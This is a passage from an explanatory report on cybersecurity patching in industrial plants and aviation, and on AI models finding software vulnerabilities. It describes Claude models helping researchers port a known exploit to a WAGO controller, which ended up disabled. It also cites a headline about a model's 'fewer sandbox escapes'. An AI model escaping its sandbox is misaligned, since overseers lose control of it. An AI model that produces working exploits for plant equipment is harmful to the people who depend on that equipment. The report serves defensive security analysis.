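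These protections can fail. Triton's victims had left their controllers' physical switch in the wrong position, and being invisible on the internet did not protect the smaller Polish plant. A firewall also does nothing against an attacker who controls a computer the rules allow through, such as the engineering workstation. An installed patch stays in place, whereas a switch or firewall rule protects the plant only until someone changes it.

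### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts new duties on the makers of most products with software that are sold in the EU. It covers industrial controllers but exempts some products that have their own rules, such as certified aircraft equipment. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. A maker that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send a national response team and ENISA an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The maker must also tell affected users.

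Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to supply security updates for at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter, and for longer if customers can reasonably expect to use it longer. They must list at least the main components in each product, publish details of the flaws they fix, and report any flaw they find in someone else's component to whoever maintains it. These disclosure duties should discourage quiet fixes like Wind River's repair of IPnet.

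The reporting period starts only when a maker knows about exploitation, which plants rarely notice. The Act also leaves installation to the owner, so in the 362-day example above, it would affect only the maker's 150 days.

### Is the delay becoming more dangerous?

Solsona Zea and colleagues write that the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to under a day in 2026, and they expect AI to uncover flaws faster than any plant can patch them. A speaker for the American Public Power Association told S&P Global in July that patches and mitigations need to speed up to match the faster discovery and exploitation of flaws. Siemens Energy's POWER Magazine article *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) puts the time AI needs to exploit a flaw at 15 minutes.

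If exploitation typically took 2.3 years, the hypothetical water works would install its fix, after 362 days, well before an attack. If exploitation took one day, the plant would be exposed for 361 days, but it would already be exposed for 332 days if exploitation took 30. Attackers becoming faster than that therefore makes little difference to a plant that patches once a year.

Discovering more flaws would make a larger difference. If 50 flaws a year are discovered in a plant's controllers and each takes a year to fix, about 50 known flaws are open at any time. If AI triples the rate of discovery, that number rises to about 150. The flaws already existed, but more people would know about them. The work of installing fixes grows more slowly than the backlog, since one firmware release can contain dozens of fixes.

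The opposing view is that most flaws deep in a plant can wait. Dragos marks only 2% or 3% of flaws for immediate action, which supports this. Parsons, in *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems*, written for the SANS Institute, says that mature organisations have stopped patching everything monthly and let engineers choose what to patch. The sharp fall in time to exploitation also applies only to flaws that attackers exploit, and few of those are in controllers.

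*AI Attacks on OT*, published on 1 December by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities, accepts that attacks are speeding up but rejects faster patching as the answer. It cites a CISA alert from the day before, which found that new AI tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but the tactics and flaws stay the same. It argues that because control systems can't be patched in three days, owners should take them off the internet and put them behind one closely managed entry point.

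That seems right for the controllers, though it makes the entry point more important. A fast attack on a newly published flaw does the most harm at boundary devices, which are mostly commodity products whose makers release fixes promptly. An owner with a spare firewall can patch the two in turn while the pumps keep running. The three-day deadline is realistic for these devices, though some of the Polish farms missed it by a wide margin.

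## Aircraft and air traffic control

The computers that move an airliner's control surfaces, run its engines and pressurise its cabin are operational technology. Their software changes even more slowly than an industrial plant's, because a regulator must approve each version before an airliner can fly with it. But an airliner also carries tablets and seatback screens that run the same operating systems as phones and office computers. Air traffic controllers rely partly on ordinary computers, some of them very old.

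### Three groups of systems

Designers usually sort an airliner's systems into three domains. The aircraft control domain contains the flight controls, engine controls and instruments. The airline information domain handles maintenance records, crew documents and messages to the company. The passenger domain provides films and Wi-Fi.

On older airliners, separate computers and wiring keep the control and passenger domains apart. Newer types, such as the Boeing 787, carry more traffic over shared networks, so they depend more on gateways that, like a plant's firewall, pass only the messages the designers have allowed. Some data has to leave the control domain because the seatback map needs the aircraft's position, but nothing in the passenger domain needs to send commands back.

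The control domain has no air gap, because it communicates by radio. The US Government Accountability Office's audit *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a system that sends flight plans and weather data from the ground to the avionics, the electronic systems that control and monitor an aircraft.

The table gives typical arrangements, which vary by type and airline.

| Part | Typical software | Overlap with office computing |
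|---|---|---|
| Flight and engine controls | Purpose-written code, often with no separate operating system | Very little |
| Shared avionics computers | Partitioned real-time operating systems | Little, but several aircraft types can share a flaw |
| Airline information systems | A mixture, including VxWorks, Linux and Windows | Partial |
| Passenger entertainment and Wi-Fi | Mostly Linux and Android | Direct or inherited |
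| Pilots' tablets | iPadOS or Windows | Direct |
| Maintenance laptops | Mostly Windows | Direct |

### Partitioned operating systems

Airliners once had a separate computer for almost every function. To save weight and wiring, designers now run many functions on a few shared computers, where a fault in one program must not disturb another. ARINC 653, an industry standard, defines how an operating system keeps the programs separate.

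The operating system gives each program its own partition, with fixed memory and a fixed share of time. For example, a computer might repeat a 100-millisecond cycle that gives 40 milliseconds to the program that guides the aircraft along its route and 10 to one that records maintenance data. If the maintenance program gets stuck in a loop, it uses up its 10 milliseconds and the route program still gets its 40. Partitions can exchange messages only through channels that the designers defined in advance.

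VxWorks 653, which runs on the 787's shared computers, and INTEGRITY-178, from Green Hills Software, are two of the best-known products. Neither is the edition a manufacturer would put in a pump controller. Wind River said that the URGENT/11 flaws in the VxWorks network stack did not affect VxWorks 653, so an inventory that lists only "VxWorks" would be misleading.

Partitioning also limits an intruder who takes over one program. However, its designers were mainly concerned with accidental faults, and every partition depends on the same operating system, so a flaw in that system could undo the separation. In 2008, INTEGRITY-178 passed one of the most demanding evaluations in the international Common Criteria security scheme, which is stronger evidence of security than most controllers have.

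### How regulators approve software and its security

Makers follow the DO-178C standard, or its European equivalent ED-12C, to get aircraft software approved. The standard grades software by the worst effect its failure could have. Level A software, whose failure could cause a catastrophe, must meet 71 objectives. Level D software, whose failure could have only minor effects, must meet 26, and level E software, which has no effect on safety, has none to meet.

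The maker has to trace each piece of code to a written requirement and show that tests have exercised it. If level A code opens a valve only when two conditions are true, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. The maker must also remove or justify code that serves no requirement. Linux is rare in critical systems largely because the maker would have to produce this evidence for code that thousands of other people wrote for other purposes. The maker can use Linux without that work in a seatback screen at level E.

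This process probably removes many of the memory errors that are common in office software and controllers. It checks that software meets its requirements, so it doesn't help when those requirements allow the software to trust a message that anyone could forge.

DO-326A and its European equivalent, ED-202A, cover deliberate interference with aircraft systems. The manufacturer identifies who could reach a system and how, works out what harm an intruder could cause, adds protections, and tests them. Companion documents cover the methods for this work and the airline's duties once the aircraft is in service.

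As with a safety controller, the maker must analyse what a change could affect and repeat the relevant reviews and tests, so even a one-line fix in level A code can need a great deal of work. The maker also checks whether the change opens a new connection or weakens a protection. The regulator, or engineers it has delegated the task to, approves the result, and each airline then schedules the installation.

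### The FAA's unfinished rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no general cybersecurity rule for airliner designs. When a design has a new kind of connection that FAA regulations don't cover, the agency issues special conditions for that design. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the applicant then proposes how it will comply and supplies a risk assessment. The FAA approves the test plans and reviews the results before it certifies the aircraft. If safety depends on precautions by the airline, the airline must also run a network security programme for the aircraft.

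In August 2024 the FAA proposed replacing these case-by-case conditions with standard requirements for large aircraft, engines and propellers. AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards For Aircraft* reports that the agency wanted to make certification cheaper and faster while keeping the current level of safety. Manufacturers would have to assess security risks and deal with the weaknesses they find. Flying's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards for Aircraft* gives the threshold for large aircraft as more than 19 passenger seats or a maximum take-off weight above 19,000 pounds.

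The proposal was still not final when GAO reported in July 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) noted on 1 June that the FAA had not yet sent a final rule for White House review. The FAA published special conditions that day for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200. PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Hack-Proof Rules for Falcon 900EX Jet*, a summary of another June notice, describes conditions that also cover unauthorised access during maintenance.

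The delay has limited effect because the FAA based the proposal mainly on its past special conditions. Older designs are the larger gap, since an airliner that the FAA certified decades ago and that has gained no new connections may never have had a formal security assessment. Europe added a general requirement to its standards for new large aircraft designs from 2021.

### How quickly certified software can change

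On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. Airbus traced the likely cause to a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, which pitch and roll the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) that in the worst case the fault could have overstressed the aircraft's structure. Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025) describes the weakness as a vulnerability to solar flares. No intruder was involved, and EASA says a software update introduced the problem.

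On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the aircraft carried passengers again. Airbus (2025) reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft still needed the work. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft it covers might need the change, at three work-hours each.

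The work went fast because the airlines reinstalled an old version of the software, so nobody had to write or certify new code. ch-aviation, an airline news service, calls the software fix essentially a reversal of a recent update, and adds that older aircraft needed new hardware. EASA's directive of July 2026 also allows later versions without the fault, but it still names only the old one.

A rollback can fix a security flaw only if the latest update introduced it. Inherited flaws are usually much older, as the IPnet flaws in VxWorks were, so reinstalling last year's version of a product would not remove them.

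New code takes much longer to review. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Boeing rewrote part of the flight-control software. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Requiring Key Boeing 737 MAX Design Changes* (2020) reports that by August 2020 the FAA had spent more than 18 months and 60,000 hours on its review. The case was exceptional because 346 people had died and the FAA was under investigation for its original approval.

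The MAX's flight management software, which guides the aircraft along its programmed route, is a more ordinary case. In versions 14 and 14.1, pilots who abandon a landing and then change the route may temporarily lose automatic vertical guidance, according to AirNav Radar's *FAA Reviews Software Issue on Boeing 737 MAX*. The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet* reports that the airline WestJet told Boeing about the fault after a flight in November 2024, but Boeing did not tell other customers for nearly two years. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*, and others reported that the FAA decided in October 2026 that the fault was not a safety risk, because pilots keep full control and get clear indications.

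Ostrower (2026) found in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* that US carriers had avoided the new software for years because of its faults and stayed on a version almost a decade old. Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* reports that Boeing is returning to older software so that it can keep delivering aircraft. The faults are not security flaws, but they matter for security because a fix released only in version 14 would not reach an airline that refuses to install that version.

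| Change | What airlines received | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A320 flight-control computer | An earlier approved version, or replacement hardware | Almost all of 6,000 aircraft within three days of the order |
| Bombardier BD-700 network ports | Physical locks | Six months to comply from March 2026 |
| 737 MAX flight controls after the crashes | New software and other design changes | More than 18 months of FAA review by August 2020 |
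| 737 MAX flight management | A new version, not yet available | Reported in November 2024; one small news site expects a fix in 2028 |

The 2028 date comes from AirPro News' *Boeing 737 MAX Navigation Glitch Delays Fix Until 2028* (2026) and is less certain than the rest of the table. The FAA's *En-Route CPDLC Participation List* (2026) also suggests a long wait, since its July advice to operators with a different fault in version 14.0 was to upgrade to version 14.2 "when available".

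The Bombardier order is the only one in the table that concerns intruders. The National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) describes locks that prevent unauthorised access to the aircraft's network. Canada's regulator had ordered a correction in January 2025. PolicyRisk's *FAA Orders Airplane Wi-Fi Locks to Foil Sky-High Hackers* (2026) gives a US deadline of six months after 4 March 2026, almost 20 months after the Canadian order, although the FAA had sent an earlier order directly to owners. The locks are a compensating control that lets owners leave certified software unchanged.

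### The Boeing 787 dispute and other disputed findings

In September 2018 Ruben Santamarta, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found code for the Boeing 787 on a publicly accessible Boeing server, and he presented his analysis in August 2019. The code included software for a component in the airline information domain that stores maintenance data and crew documents. WIRED's *A Boeing Code Leak Exposes Security Flaws Deep in a 787's Guts* reports that he found many memory errors in that software and thought an intruder could use them as a first step towards the flight controls.

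Boeing replied that IOActive had examined only one part of the network "using rudimentary tools", without access to the whole system. Boeing put a 787 into flight mode and had its own engineers try to exploit the flaws. According to Professional Security, it concluded that other defences in the network blocked the attacks. ABC7 Chicago's *Boeing 787 jet entertainment system software vulnerable to hacking, engineer says* printed an FAA statement that the agency was satisfied with the assessment of the issue. The headline wrongly places the component in the entertainment system.

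Santamarta had no 787 on which to confirm the attack route he proposed. In a later account, Reversemode (2022), he says that he had acknowledged this limit and asked for outside verification, and that his evidence showed the domains were not physically isolated. Boeing disputes that an intruder could use the errors to reach critical systems, so the two sides disagree more about the defences around the code than about the code itself. Boeing's tests are better evidence on those defences because they used a real aircraft, but nobody outside the process can check them.

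Other findings have met similar replies:

- In 2017 an official at the US Department of Homeland Security said his team had remotely broken into a parked Boeing 757 the year before. The details are classified. Boeing, which had observed the test, said it did not identify any vulnerabilities in the aircraft.
- Santamarta had earlier reported flaws in satellite communication equipment. Smithsonian Magazine reports that an aviation industry group answered that its members had studied the problem years before and put safeguards in place, though at least one supplier still issued a patch.
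- A US government alert described research in which false engine, altitude and airspeed readings reached the pilot's instruments in light aircraft. According to Flying's *DHS Issues Warning On Cybersecurity In Light Aircraft*, the industry had recognised the threat for decades and developed protections. The research required physical access to the aircraft.

Pilots' tablets are the clearest case of shared vulnerabilities in the cockpit. Pilots use them for charts and to calculate take-off speeds, and often take them to hotels. Pen Test Partners, a British security company, reported in 2024 that an Airbus tablet app had a standard protection for network connections switched off. In principle, someone on the same Wi-Fi network could have altered the performance data. Airbus had fixed the app by then, and said that other checks on the data meant there was no safety issue. That is plausible because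 pilots cross-check such figures, but a wrong take-off speed can cause an accident even if no intruder reaches the avionics.

### Radio messages without authentication

The most serious published flaws in certified equipment are in radio standards. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. CISA (2025) released an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, on 21 January 2025, after researchers from Italy and Switzerland reported two flaws. According to the advisory, an attacker could use one flaw to make nonexistent aircraft appear on the pilots' display and possibly trigger a false instruction to climb or descend. An attacker could use the other to switch off the system's climb and descend instructions.

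CISA says exploiting the flaws is possible in a laboratory but requires very specific conditions and is unlikely elsewhere. After consulting the FAA, it concluded that a newer collision-avoidance system or an upgraded transponder fully fixes the second flaw. The first has no mitigation. CISA describes both as complex to exploit, but the severity score for the second rates its complexity as low, so both descriptions warrant some caution.

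In August 2026 CISA (2026) released an advisory on a system that lets controllers and pilots exchange text messages instead of speaking. CraftedSignal's *Vulnerabilities in ATN-B1 Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* (2026) lists five flaws caused by the radio link's lack of encryption and authentication. An attacker could insert false messages or end a session. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-71410* (2026), losing a session means a return to voice communication and more work for the controller.

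According to CISA's summary, reproduced in Viry.cz's *CVE-2025-71409*, the flaws do not make an aircraft unsafe but can reduce safety margins by delaying instructions. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-71412* (2026) repeats the view that exploitation outside a laboratory is unlikely. No mitigation is available.

These weaknesses are specific to aviation, but they resemble the lack of passwords on controller commands described in OT:ICEFALL. A maker can meet every objective in DO-178C and produce equipment with these flaws, because the flaws are in the standard for the radio messages. Correcting them would require many countries to change aircraft and ground stations together.

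### Air traffic control

Old equipment is common in air traffic control. In September 2024 GAO reported that the FAA had rated 51 of its 138 systems as unsustainable and another 54 as potentially unsustainable, about three-quarters in total. The ratings reflect factors such as spare parts and outdated technology as well as security. In June 2025 the FAA's acting head told Congress that a replacement programme would end the use of floppy disks and paper strips. Press accounts described Windows 95 computers at some facilities.

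An isolated Windows 95 computer that reads floppy disks may be hard for an outsider to reach. New systems will probably have more connections and more commodity software, so modernisation could increase the vulnerabilities shared with office computers even as it removes unsupported products.

GAO's 2026 audit checked how the FAA manages the security of these systems. The FAA requires a full assessment before a system goes into use, a partial one every year and a new authorisation every three years. Of the eight systems GAO examined, only one had a current assessment. Two were in operation without ever having had an initial authorisation, four had missed an annual assessment, and one had missed both the annual assessment and the three-year renewal. The sample was small and deliberately included two systems that the FAA had classed as unsustainable, so these proportions may not hold across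 all FAA systems.

Monitoring has improved but is incomplete. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2024 that the FAA did not monitor 62 of 85 air traffic systems in near real time, partly because it worried that monitoring could interfere with air traffic. By June 2026, according to the FAA, 20 of the 62 had monitoring, one had closed, and six either could not be monitored or were about to close. Monitoring had yet to be added to the other 35.

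BeyondMachines describes a maximum-severity flaw in VizAir, an aviation weather system from Radiometrics used at airports. Anyone who could reach the system could change its settings without a password, including the runway in use, and mislead pilots and controllers. Radiometrics says it has updated every affected system. Such complete patching is unusual for operational technology, and was probably possible because the company manages a small number of installations itself.

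### Airlines and maintenance laptops

Airlines depend on commodity computing for crew schedules, bookings and flight planning. Delta's cancellations after the CrowdStrike failure came from problems with these systems. In September 2025 ransomware hit check-in software from Collins Aerospace, and airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin had to check in passengers by hand. This delayed many flights even though the aircraft were fit to fly.

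A maintenance laptop is the closest thing an airline has to an engineering workstation. Technicians use it to read fault records and, on many aircraft, to load new software. It connects directly to the aircraft and often runs Windows, so it shares that system's vulnerabilities. Newer aircraft, such as the 787, check a digital signature before accepting new software, while older ones may rely on part numbers, paperwork and the technician. None of the controllers in OT:ICEFALL had signature checks for their control programs.

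The laptop also falls near the boundary between two US regulators' responsibilities. The FAA regulates the security of the aircraft, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sets security rules for airlines and airports. GAO reports that TSA's 2023 cybersecurity order excludes anything that contributes to an aircraft's airworthiness, whether it is on board or not. The FAA would therefore seem to be responsible for a laptop that loads flight software, and TSA for the office network it connects to overnight. Three of the 11 companies and organisations that GAO consulted had trouble understanding TSA's role.

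### How little testing is public

GAO says there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics. The same audit lists weaknesses that intruders exploited "in avionics and ground systems", including unsupported operating systems and factory-set passwords, but most of these are in ground equipment. GAO also evidently doesn't count false GPS signals as cyberattacks, though they regularly mislead airliners' navigation near war zones.

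The absence of known attacks would be more reassuring if more people had tested avionics and published the results. In 2020 GAO recommended that the FAA issue guidance on independent security testing of new designs, and that it consider periodic testing of aircraft in service. The FAA accepted the first recommendation and rejected the second. GAO now finds that certification follows all the key practices it identified, but it compared documents and did not test an aircraft. By September 2024 the FAA had run penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, on 21 of its most important ground systems, but the audit doesn't give the results.

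Outside researchers can rarely fill the gap. An airliner costs tens of millions of dollars, makers keep their code private, and some access agreements require secrecy. Researchers test what they can get, such as a leaked program, a tablet app or radio equipment on a bench, and publish when they find flaws. If they tested ten products, found flaws in three and published only those, the published failure rate would be 100% when the true rate was 30%. Makers' own statements are biased towards understating flaws.

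The published evidence can't support a percentage for airliners comparable to the 13% of controller firmware in OT:ICEFALL that runs Linux. Tablets, maintenance laptops and most passenger systems clearly share flaws with office and consumer products. The certification standards give good reason to expect little commodity code in flight controls, but this is inferred from the rules, not measured.

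The FAA has also studied how AI could help predict and prevent attacks on aviation, in a project that GAO says produced a framework for the industry. The research programme that develops such tools is small, and its budget request fell from $6.4 million for 2024 to $4.6 million for 2026. Like Santamarta, an AI model that searched avionics code might find real errors in one component, but it would need access to the whole aircraft, or the maker's help, to show whether an intruder could use them.

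## AI vulnerability discovery in source code, firmware and devices

An AI model can flag a possible flaw in any code it can read, but someone then has to confirm it, which for plant equipment is often harder than finding it.

### What a model needs

A compiler turns source code into instructions for a particular chip and drops most of the names and comments that make the code readable. Anyone can read the source code of Linux or OpenSSL, but controller makers usually keep theirs private, so outsiders have only the compiled firmware. Tools can turn firmware back into something like source code, but without the names, and they work less well on the unusual chips in some controllers.

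A model can test suspected vulnerabilities on a running copy of the target. An engineer can start a copy of OpenSSL on a laptop in seconds and discard it if it breaks, but a protective relay has to be bought, and a bad test can ruin it. An emulator, a program that imitates the device's hardware, can sometimes run the firmware instead, but it may also have to imitate the sensors and special chips that the firmware uses.

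The model also needs a signal that a suspected flaw is real. Crashes are the best signal, because a program that crashes every time it receives a certain message clearly has a problem. A missing permission check causes no crash, so only someone who knows what the program was supposed to do can tell that it should have refused a stranger's request.

Open-source software on an ordinary computer meets all these needs, while a benchmark built from controllers would be much harder to run. CyberGym, an academic benchmark, uses known flaws in open-source software. In its main task, the model gets the source code and a description of a flaw and has to reproduce it. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the best scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

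### The 2026 record on commodity software

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started Project Glasswing in April 2026. The company gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in widely used software largely by itself. The Hacker News (2026) reported a month later that the project had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, 6,202 of them in over 1,000 open-source projects. Techzine reported that one partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them as high or critical.

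In October, Anthropic reported that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July. Its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by then, and more than 33,000 of all these flaws were rated high or critical (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026)). Only some partners answered the survey behind the 129,000 figure, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate assumes the other partners found about as much, but those with impressive results were probably more likely to reply.

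*Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude, one of the newer models, found 493 issues across 25 projects. Some were protections that had silently stopped working, and others led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to Linux machines remotely. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and said it was better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

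Fixes have come much more slowly. Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source scans. The figures below come from coverage of those totals in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

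| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Confirmed by reviewers | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 23,019 | 1,726 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 4,576 (on 26 August) | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,009 | 217 |

The 217 confirmed patches cover 4.3% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to software maintainers. This is a fairer measure than dividing by 37,966, because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. By the end of November the number of confirmed patches was 629, or 12.4%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Most of that increase is probably due to bookkeeping, since Anthropic updates its ledger in infrequent batches and VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, had already traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work. Even 12.4% is low, and Anthropic (2026) concedes that the project has not yet reduced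 cyber risk enough.

### Disputed counts

VulnCheck thinks the project is overhyped. The project's 442 CVEs are about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and attackers are known to have used only two of them, one in a web publishing system and one in a file server. But CVEs are a poor measure of what the partners found, because they leave out flaws in private software and flaws fixed before release. The exploitation figure is more useful, although attackers have had only a few months to use these flaws.

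The model's accuracy is also disputed. Reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 candidates they had checked by 2 November. VulnCheck doubts the figure because Anthropic has marked more than 1,650 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. Duplicates are real flaws that somebody else also found, so they don't count against the model's accuracy, but withdrawals might. If all 419 were mistakes that reviewers had first confirmed, the rate would still be about 88%.

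The reviewers had seen only a sixth of the candidates, though, and they may have started with the most convincing. Results without human review look worse. In October Anthropic began sending unreviewed model reports to open-source projects that ask for them. The maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data, had published 34 of these reports when VulnCheck checked. They had rejected 19 (76% of those they had assessed), confirmed six as low severity and not decided on nine. The sample is tiny and comes from a project that many people had already searched for vulnerabilities, but the rejection rate is close to what Dragos found when it counted its own model's mistakes.

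### Dragos's tests on its own software

Dragos joined Glasswing to search its own industrial network monitoring products for vulnerabilities. Dragos' *Refuted by Default* reports both failures and successes, which makes it the most informative public account of AI vulnerability discovery in OT software.

Dragos first wrote down how each product was built, including what an outsider could reach and which protections existed. Some copies of the model then looked for flaws, with instructions to report every suspicion. Other copies tried to disprove each claim without seeing the argument for it, and rejected the claim if they were unsure. Dragos withheld the argument because a persuasive one tended to make the checker accept the claim. Dragos then tested some of the surviving findings on isolated copies of its products, and a final copy of the model criticised the written report.

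The largest run covered every part of one product release. In the table, an attack chain is a series of flaws that together let an intruder get further than any one of them would alone.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Code searched | 63 repositories |
| Effort | 3 days, about 6,900 copies of the model, about 400 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) |
| Suspected flaws | 2,094 |
| Disproved by the checkers | About 79% |
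| Left for engineers to sort | 440 |
| Attack chains tested on a running copy | 10 |
| Fully reproduced | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 4 |
| Failed | 1 |

At an hour each, an engineer would need a year of full-time work to check 2,094 suspicions and 11 weeks to check 440. The 440 are still only the suspicions that remained after copies of a model debated them. In separate tests against running products, Dragos reduced 1,174 raw findings to 313 distinct ones and proved 86 (27%) of those.

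The model also overestimated severity. It initially rated eight of the ten chains as critical, but only two kept that rating after testing and criticism. One chain depended on behaviour that the product's actual settings did not allow, which reading the code had not revealed. The final critic passed one report as written, rejected one and sent eight back for correction.

The most expensive failed run used 748 copies of the model and 68.7 million tokens but confirmed no flaws, because the test account had no permission to reach the code under test. After Dragos corrected the account and ran the same candidates again, it confirmed 12 flaws, four of them critical, using 3.7 million tokens, about a nineteenth as many. A badly built test can therefore produce the same result as secure software. Good tests are much harder to build for controllers, so a search that finds no flaws in a controller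 is weak evidence that it has none.

Dragos reports less about the flaws its process missed. Before Dragos used a search method on new code, the method had to rediscover at least four of six known problems, so a method that missed a third of them could still pass. The checkers later disproved one of the six by experiment, and Dragos corrected its records.

Dragos is describing its own product and method, but it has little reason to invent a run that wasted 68.7 million tokens. A more serious limit is that its products run on ordinary servers, virtual machines and cloud services, so they are much closer to office software than to a relay. The tests are good evidence about plant monitoring software but weaker evidence about the software that operates a plant's valves.

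### The maker's advantage

Dragos argues from this experience that AI helps a product's maker more than an intruder using the same model, because the maker knows more about the code. It calls this home-field advantage. An outsider who points a model at Dragos's products has to work from compiled programs, public manuals and guesswork, while Dragos has source code, design documents and copies of the product that it can rebuild after every failed test.

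The failed run supports the argument, since Dragos could find the mistake in its set-up only because it controlled the whole system. The maker can also fix what it finds. Dragos says it dealt with all the flaws in its normal patch cycle. Anthropic reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, compared with 629 confirmed fixes in other people's open-source projects. The internal figure may include configuration errors as well as flaws in code.

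The advantage is smaller in much of OT:

- Open-source components give the maker no head start in reading the code, because outsiders have the same source.
- Makers of old controllers may have lost the documents, the test equipment or the staff who understood the product.
- Plant owners are outsiders too. The invented water works has the same compiled firmware as an intruder and must rely on the maker to search it.
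- Plants can take a year to install a fix.

So the argument holds best for a maker that still develops its product and whose customers update it. Dragos fits that description well, but the maker of a 15-year-old dosing controller does not.

### Forescout's controller test

In 2026, Forescout tested whether an outsider could use AI to adapt an exploit, a working program that takes advantage of a flaw, from one device to another. Its researchers already had an exploit for one model of WAGO controller, based on a flaw in the Nucleus network stack that has been public since 2021. They used two Claude models to adapt it to a related WAGO controller, without source code for either device.

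The researchers succeeded, but the models needed a lot of help from an experienced researcher, who corrected false leads and supplied missing information. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of working sessions and cost $535.74 in fees. When the researchers tried to extend the exploit, they permanently disabled the controller.

The $535.74 leaves out the researcher's time, the earlier stages and the ruined device. Forescout acknowledges that the same person might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and without ruining the controller. The figure also comes from a single success on an already known flaw, so the result measures how well a model can reuse a discovery. Dragos's corrected run used 3.7 million tokens to confirm 12 new flaws, while Forescout's models generated 1.3 million to port one old flaw to a related product. The comparison is crude because the tasks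 differ, but the gap is in the direction that Dragos's argument predicts.

While looking for the known flaw, a model pointed to a different problem in the compiled firmware. Forescout's manual review suggested that it might be a new vulnerability, and the researchers set it aside for later. If they confirm it, a general-purpose model will have found an unknown flaw in a controller without access to its source code.

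The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models. Forescout expects the cost and the need for experts to fall, as they did for ordinary software. Forescout sells protection for this kind of equipment, but the prediction is reasonable. It's less clear that stronger models will help much with broken devices, because they still have to learn what a controller does by trying things on it.

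### Windows and Linux hosts

Any vulnerability found in the Windows or Linux versions used in offices also exists in control-room computers running the same versions, so finding it doesn't require studying the plant. The same is true of boundary devices such as firewalls. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, is a Glasswing partner.

When AI models find flaws in current software, plants that run older versions can end up worse off, unless attackers would have found the same flaws anyway. Suppose models find 30 new flaws in Windows 11, 20 of them in code that Microsoft also used in Windows 10. Microsoft fixes all 30, and office computers are patched within weeks. Control-room machines on an unsupported edition of Windows 10 now have 20 publicly known flaws that will never get an ordinary fix.

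Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different searchers are finding the same flaws more often as models improve. For this reason, from January 2027 Anthropic will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, and 45 days for other flaws.

### Open-source components in firmware

Models have also found vulnerabilities in open-source components, where they have been most productive. Anthropic reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects. It is unknown how many of those projects end up in controllers, but manufacturers build software like OpenSSH and curl into embedded Linux.

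The PHP flaws of October 2026 show that a vulnerability found in shared software can affect industrial devices even if the finder has never heard of their manufacturer. Twelve days after the PHP project disclosed the flaws, WAGO published a notice, listed in CERT@VDE's *WAGO* (2026), that several of its Linux-based devices were affected if the built-in web server was on.

WAGO was quick because it knew what was in its products, and many makers don't know what is in theirs. A search by library name alone would produce false alarms, because some controllers contain a version too old to have the new flaw.

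Shorter disclosure periods make slow tracing more dangerous. Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch for the library is available. If an equipment maker took 308 days, as Schneider Electric did over AMNESIA:33, the details would be public for about nine months before its customers had any update to install. Anthropic says it will agree to longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. But it negotiates with whoever receives the report, which for a library is the maintainer, who may not know which relays contain it.

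### Licensed real-time systems and runtimes

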